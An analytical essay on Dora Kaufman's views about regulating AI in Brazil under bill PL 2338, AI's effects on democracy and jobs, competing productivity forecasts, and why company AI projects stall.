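The bill did not cover generative AI, and Kaufman did not see how anyone would inspect such opaque technology. She feared a law so complicated that only large companies could comply, or so general that it protected nobody. She wanted the Senate to treat the debate as urgent, but not the vote. Brazil had spent five years debating its internet law, she said, and the European Union had been working on AI rules since 2018.

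She proposed a council of sector regulators and university research institutes. It would start from PL 2338 and work out what the bill meant in each field, and it might later coordinate enforcement. She thought this would achieve more than hearings at which each expert had ten minutes.

Tainá Junquilho, a law professor who spoke just before Kaufman, wanted faster action and a central authority. She asked who would inspect and audit without one, and warned that Brazil's 2024 municipal elections were approaching. The two partly agreed on institutions, since Junquilho would have given each sector regulator a seat on the central body and Kaufman accepted some central coordination. Junquilho's question is hardest to answer for uses such as recruitment software, which have no obvious sector regulator.

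The Senate passed an amended bill in December 2024. As a compromise between the two positions, it gave the national data protection authority the job of coordinating the sector regulators. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, and Congress was still discussing it in August 2025.

### What to regulate, and when

A law on AI also has to define AI, and Kaufman notes that judges need a workable definition more than engineers do. At the 2022 hearing, Fabro Steibel of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro recommended following the European draft, which combined a general definition with a list of techniques in an annex. The adopted AI Act dropped that list and instead defines an AI system by whether it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs.

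Kaufman herself defines AI by the task it performs, so her definition would not become outdated whenever engineers invented a new method. But it covers only systems that replace a human decision. Read literally, it would exclude software that only advises a doctor, which is the kind of AI she recommends. A law based on her definition would also have to cover systems that influence decisions without making them.

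Deciding when to regulate is harder. Kaufman's 2025 essay describes the dilemma that the British researcher David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology's effects become clear only when it is in wide use, and by then it is hard for legislators to control.

PL 2338 illustrates the first problem. According to Junquilho, generative AI arrived a week before the jurists delivered their report, so their draft contained nothing about it. That supports Kaufman's call for patience in 2023. But Collingridge's argument also counts against her, because companies and public bodies kept adopting AI while Congress debated. Her answer in 2022 was a flexible law, which lets legislators start before they know everything. That is a better answer than waiting for the subject to mature, because a new kind of system could appear after any report.

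Europe's experience supports some of her doubts about complicated rules. She wrote in 2025 that the AI Act was meeting political and commercial resistance, and that the European Commission was moving to ease the rules, especially for smaller companies. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

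In a December column, Kaufman (2023) presents Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace, which called for a binding international treaty on AI, particularly on autonomous weapons. She mostly quotes him and calls the message a fitting end to a year of AI hype. In one quoted passage, which is close to her own account of bias, Francis says research and innovation are not neutral, because they reflect the personal, social and cultural values of their time.

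### Democracy and shared facts

In 2023, Kaufman told the senators that she knew of no case in which AI had significantly changed an election result. She cited *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Yochai Benkler and colleagues, to dispute the common belief that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had decided the 2016 US election. She still wanted Brazil's electoral court to prepare.

By 2025 her concern had broadened from election results to whether citizens could agree on basic facts. She writes in the Fundação Itaú issue that democracy needs this agreement as well as disagreement. If algorithms show each person a different version of events, people cannot even agree on what their society's problems are. Generative AI makes this worse by producing convincing false images and videos.

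She acknowledges that American polarisation began before AI, but says AI has amplified it. The evidence for that is mixed. Another article in the issue cites *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), which found that most of what American adults see on Facebook comes from sources they tend to agree with. As the title indicates, people can get their news from separate sources without that separation making them more polarised. Fabricated videos are a different danger that a law could address directly, for example by requiring labels.

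### Protection and development

Ronaldo Lemos and João Victor Archegas, writing in the same Fundação Itaú issue, think Brazil focuses too much on containing risk. They say PL 2338 deals almost exclusively with risks and does little to encourage open innovation. Without support for Brazilian AI, shared data and computing power, they argue, the country will depend on foreign systems that it can barely adapt to its own culture. They point to Yiwu, China, where more than 300 traders used AI to write scripts and translate product videos, and raised their profits by 15%.

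The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, presses for stronger protection. Junquilho gave the senators its technical note on PL 2338 in 2023. Rená, whose institute belongs to the coalition, had told the jurists that the law should aim to eliminate discrimination, not just reduce it. He said nobody is obliged to work in AI, so those who choose to innovate must accept liability for the harm they cause. Otherwise, he argued, the harm would fall on people who were already vulnerable.

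Kaufman shares part of each position. She told the Senate in 2023 that regulation had to come with infrastructure and money for research, much as Lemos and Archegas later argued. She also wants liability rules and a right of appeal, but she told the jurists it was no use demanding an end to all discrimination. Rená has the better argument on that point. A law can prohibit discrimination without assuming it will disappear, and courts can then decide what a company should reasonably have done to prevent it.

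## Work, productivity and the use of AI in companies

Kaufman's 2022 collection of columns includes one called "Growing inequality in the labour market" and another that asks how to avoid a class of "unemployables", people whose skills no employer wants. She discussed AI's effects on workers more fully in *Cadernos Vale a Pena Perguntar* ("Worth asking notebooks"; Comin, Camelo and colleagues, 2023), a booklet of interviews with six specialists. By 2026 she was writing more about why companies gain so little from AI.

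### Displaced workers and falling pay

In the interview, Kaufman says automation has been removing jobs in Brazil for decades. Banks employed 900,000 people in 1986 and about 300,000 in 2023. AI extends automation to mental work that ordinary software could not do.

Kaufman expects displaced workers to find fewer alternative jobs than in the past. When factories automated in the last century, the growing service sector offered other jobs, but today's new businesses rely on technology more than on staff. She also expects pay to fall, because more people will compete for the few tasks that only humans can do.

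AI could also raise pay. If it drafts a contract in minutes but a lawyer still has to check and sign it, the lawyer's time may become more valuable because every contract has to wait for it. Pay is likely to fall where many people can do the work AI leaves to them and rise where few can. This makes training important, and Kaufman recommends retraining and good technical education, since many AI-related jobs do not need a degree. She also wants health care and pensions for small entrepreneurs, because more than half of Brazilians have no formal employment contract.

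In the booklet by Comin and colleagues, the USP sociologist Glauco Arbix notes that the twentieth century created more jobs than it destroyed. Álvaro Comin, also a sociologist at USP, in effect replies that a net gain in jobs is not enough, because the people who lose the old jobs often cannot do the new ones. He describes middle-aged factory workers who end up driving for Uber, with less income, security and status.

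Brazil's recent figures fit Comin's account better than the idea of an unemployable class. Unemployment was 5.8%, one of the lowest rates in recent years, according to a 9 August article in Correio Braziliense (2026). Yet 80% of employers in a survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup had trouble hiring. A decline like the one Comin describes may not show up in the unemployment rate, because a former factory worker who now drives for an app counts as employed.

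### Tasks, jobs and who keeps the value

In her April 2026 article, Kaufman says AI replaces tasks in every occupation but usually not whole jobs. She follows the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 analysed jobs as collections of tasks and asked which of those tasks computers could do.

AI can lead to layoffs even when it takes over only part of each job. Suppose ten clerks process 100 insurance claims a day, and AI takes over 40% of each clerk's work. Six clerks can now process the same 100 claims, so the insurer could dismiss four. It could instead keep all ten and either process about 167 claims a day, if it had enough customers, or let the clerks go home earlier.

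Kaufman asks who keeps the value that automation creates. She takes the question from *Power and Progress*, in which Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that institutions and power determine who benefits from an innovation. Despite her earlier worry about inequality, she thinks workers have kept most of the gains so far, by using generative AI without telling their employers. She admits that she bases this on observing the market and lacks solid empirical evidence.

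If she is right, that would help explain why employees find AI useful while their companies see little benefit. A clerk who finishes early and says nothing keeps the time saved. But her claim has the same weakness that Acemoglu finds in the technology industry's main defence, that ordinary statistics miss AI's benefits. He replies that nobody can prove gains without measuring them. Workers also might not keep hidden gains for long, since an employer who noticed could raise targets or cut staff.

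### A small forecast and a large one

Kaufman relies on Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* for the size of the gains. Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 15%, the economy becomes roughly 0.7% more productive over the decade.

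Kaufman reports this as GDP growth of between 0.5% and 1%. Her range fits his productivity estimate better than his GDP estimates, which are about 1% to 1.5% because they include extra investment. She compares his forecast with a 2023 one by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, which she reports as gains of 1.5% a year. Their figure is for US output per worker over the ten years after AI comes into wide use. It compounds to about 16% over the decade, so the two forecasts are much further apart than they appear in her article.

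Kaufman objects to Goldman Sachs's assumptions that most workers will use the time they save productively and that many displaced workers will find new jobs. She cites mass layoffs and persistent unemployment. Brazil's low unemployment rate weakens her objection to the assumption about new jobs, at least in Brazil.

Acemoglu's forecast depends on what AI can do cheaply, which has changed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, about seven months after Kaufman's article, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

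These are complete projects, so the result also weakens her point that AI mostly replaces tasks, but it does not overturn that point. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and an employee does much that a freelance brief leaves out, such as working out what a client needs.

Better models don't automatically justify the Goldman Sachs forecast either. If companies automated all of the 20% in Acemoglu's calculation and still saved 15% on each task, the gain would be only 3%. To reach 16%, AI would have to affect much more of the economy, save much more on each task or lead to new products that his calculation leaves out.

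### Brazil and its young workers

Kaufman also cites a December 2025 OECD paper on why poorer countries may gain less from AI. They have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services in which AI is most useful. Poor digital infrastructure, low education levels, limited access to finance and weak regulation also slow adoption. This argument is about low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so it does not automatically apply to Brazil, which the World Bank classifies as upper-middle-income.

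The economist Kubota, discussing research by the government institute Ipea in Correio Braziliense (2025), said infrastructure problems were holding back AI in Brazil and expected it to replace workers more slowly than people had imagined. Comin adds that businesses have less reason to buy expensive technology where wages are low. But slow adoption can delay growth as well as job losses.

The best Brazilian evidence on jobs comes from Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil* ("Generative AI and the labour market in Brazil"). He cites an estimate that almost 30 million Brazilians, 29.6% of workers, had jobs with some exposure to generative AI in the third quarter of 2025. About 5.2 million were in the most exposed group. Exposure means only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, so Duque tried to measure what had actually happened to jobs.

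He used data from just before ChatGPT's release to estimate how likely people were to have a job highly exposed to AI, given their age, sex, education, race and place of residence. He then checked whether the groups with the highest likelihood did worse than others through mid-2025. He could not just compare occupations, because AI might already have pushed people to change theirs.

Among people aged 18 to 29, the more exposed groups became less likely to have a job, and their pay fell relative to others. The effects were close to zero for those aged 30 to 59 for most of the period, though older workers' pay fell somewhat towards the end. Duque thinks AI is taking over the simpler tasks that companies used to give to beginners. His evidence is only suggestive, because he had data for only three quarters before ChatGPT's release to judge whether young workers' prospects were already changing.

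Kaufman's worry about inequality holds up better here than her worry about a permanently unemployable class. The early losses fall on people trying to start a career. Retraining experienced workers will not help these beginners much, because they need employers who will still hire and train them.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

What beginners learn also depends on how they use AI. Kaufman reports research in which Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues distinguish three ways of working with it. "Centaurs" keep control and use AI only for selected parts of the work. "Cyborgs" set the direction and let AI carry out the work, but they question and correct it in a continuous dialogue. "Self-automators" hand over most of the control.

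An analyst writing a market report as a centaur might have AI check the calculations but decide alone what they mean. A cyborg would write the whole report with AI, challenging each draft, while a self-automator would ask for a finished report and send it on. Kaufman favours the centaur as the best balance between efficiency and human control, which fits her view that a person must answer for the decision.

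A survey by the software company GoTo gives some support to Kaufman's concern about giving up control. Half of the professionals surveyed said they depended on AI more than they would like, and 39% thought it was reducing skills they used to develop naturally (Correio Braziliense, 2 August 2026). These figures reflect the respondents' own beliefs, as the survey did not test their skills.

The centaur also needs to know which parts of a job AI does well. An experienced analyst may be able to tell, but a beginner often can't, and the right division of labour changes as the models improve. A company that wants centaurs therefore has to let junior staff do some work that AI could do faster.

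### Why company projects stall

In her February article, Kaufman cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one function, but about two thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. She blames executives who, under pressure from boards and shareholders, start projects that produce headlines but no measurable gain in productivity.

Kaufman says companies also buy AI as if it were ordinary software that they can just install and use. They leave it to the IT department and carry on as before. When the results disappoint, people blame the technology instead of the way the company adopted it. In her 2023 interview, she had already distinguished between using AI to improve an existing process and redesigning the product or organisation around it.

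A Swedish breast-screening trial shows how redesigning a task around AI can reduce the work involved. Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the trial AI helped to decide which scans needed a second reader. Interim results showed 44% less reading work, as ecancer reported in January 2026. The clinics would have saved little of that work if they had added AI and still had two radiologists read every scan. In the full results, from about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*).

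McKinsey's figures do not show that bad management caused the delays. Some pilots may be recent, and some companies may have rightly decided not to expand a project. Kaufman herself lists other obstacles, including unreliable results, high costs, hard-to-measure risks and the gap in knowledge between IT staff and managers.

She thinks most diagnoses overlook another problem, which is that AI that finds only correlations cannot answer a manager's "what if?" questions, such as how the profit margin would change if the company cut a price by 10% or launched a product in March instead of October. A retailer can test a price cut by making it in some randomly chosen shops and comparing them with the rest. A launch date is harder to test, because the company can't launch the same product twice. But many stalled projects probably involve work that doesn't require "what if?" answers, such as summarising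 documents or answering customers. Her point about unchanged processes explains those better.

### Literacy for staff, "evangelisation" for executives

By June, Kaufman was putting more weight on people's lack of preparation. She cites a survey by Prosci, a company that sells training in managing change, in which human factors accounted for 63% of the difficulties in introducing AI. In another, from Google Cloud, 64% of executives felt an urgent need to adopt generative AI, but more than half said their organisations lacked the critical skills. Both companies sell something that would help with the problem they found, so their figures are weak evidence of its size.

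Her solution is two kinds of training. Staff in every department need "literacy", the ability to find, manage and judge knowledge about AI, so that they can supervise it at each step. Senior executives need what she calls "evangelisation", which should teach them that ordinary programs give predictable results whereas AI deals in probabilities, so its risks need constant monitoring. They should also identify where AI adds value before choosing a strategy, include its risks when calculating returns, and judge productivity by results instead of by how much staff use AI.

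This is sensible advice, but "evangelisation" is a poor name for it. Kaufman notes that the word comes from the Greek for "good news" and that the technology industry uses it for passionate advocacy, yet an executive who understood everything on her list might well decide against a project. The idea took shape at the launch of Oracle's Builders Club, where most people presumably hoped companies would buy more AI. Its content is less promotional than its name, though, and she had already stressed the shift to probabilities in 2023.

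The division also seems too sharp. Executives need literacy to judge suppliers' claims, and staff who use a system daily may know best where it adds value. Kaufman wants both kinds of training at the same time, but a company that followed her scheme literally could leave strategy to executives with the least contact with the daily work.

### Authorship and creative work

Kaufman's April article cites a warning from the *Harvard Business Review* that AI can make a company's operations more productive while weakening its ability to innovate, because people have less reason to look for new ideas. According to the magazine, leaders tend to put efficiency and convenience ahead of creative capacity.

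Kaufman's October interview with Meio & Mensagem, titled as a question about whether Brazilian creativity can challenge AI, covers authorship and the difficulties AI poses for Brazilian culture. Searches found no written text in which she says who should count as the author of a work made with AI, so her position is unclear.

Authorship affects pay as well as prestige. If an illustrator uses AI to produce a campaign, the client must decide whether to pay for the hours worked, the idea or the right to use the images. Many of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* involve design, animation or video, so creative freelancers are already competing with AI for some of the work they sell.
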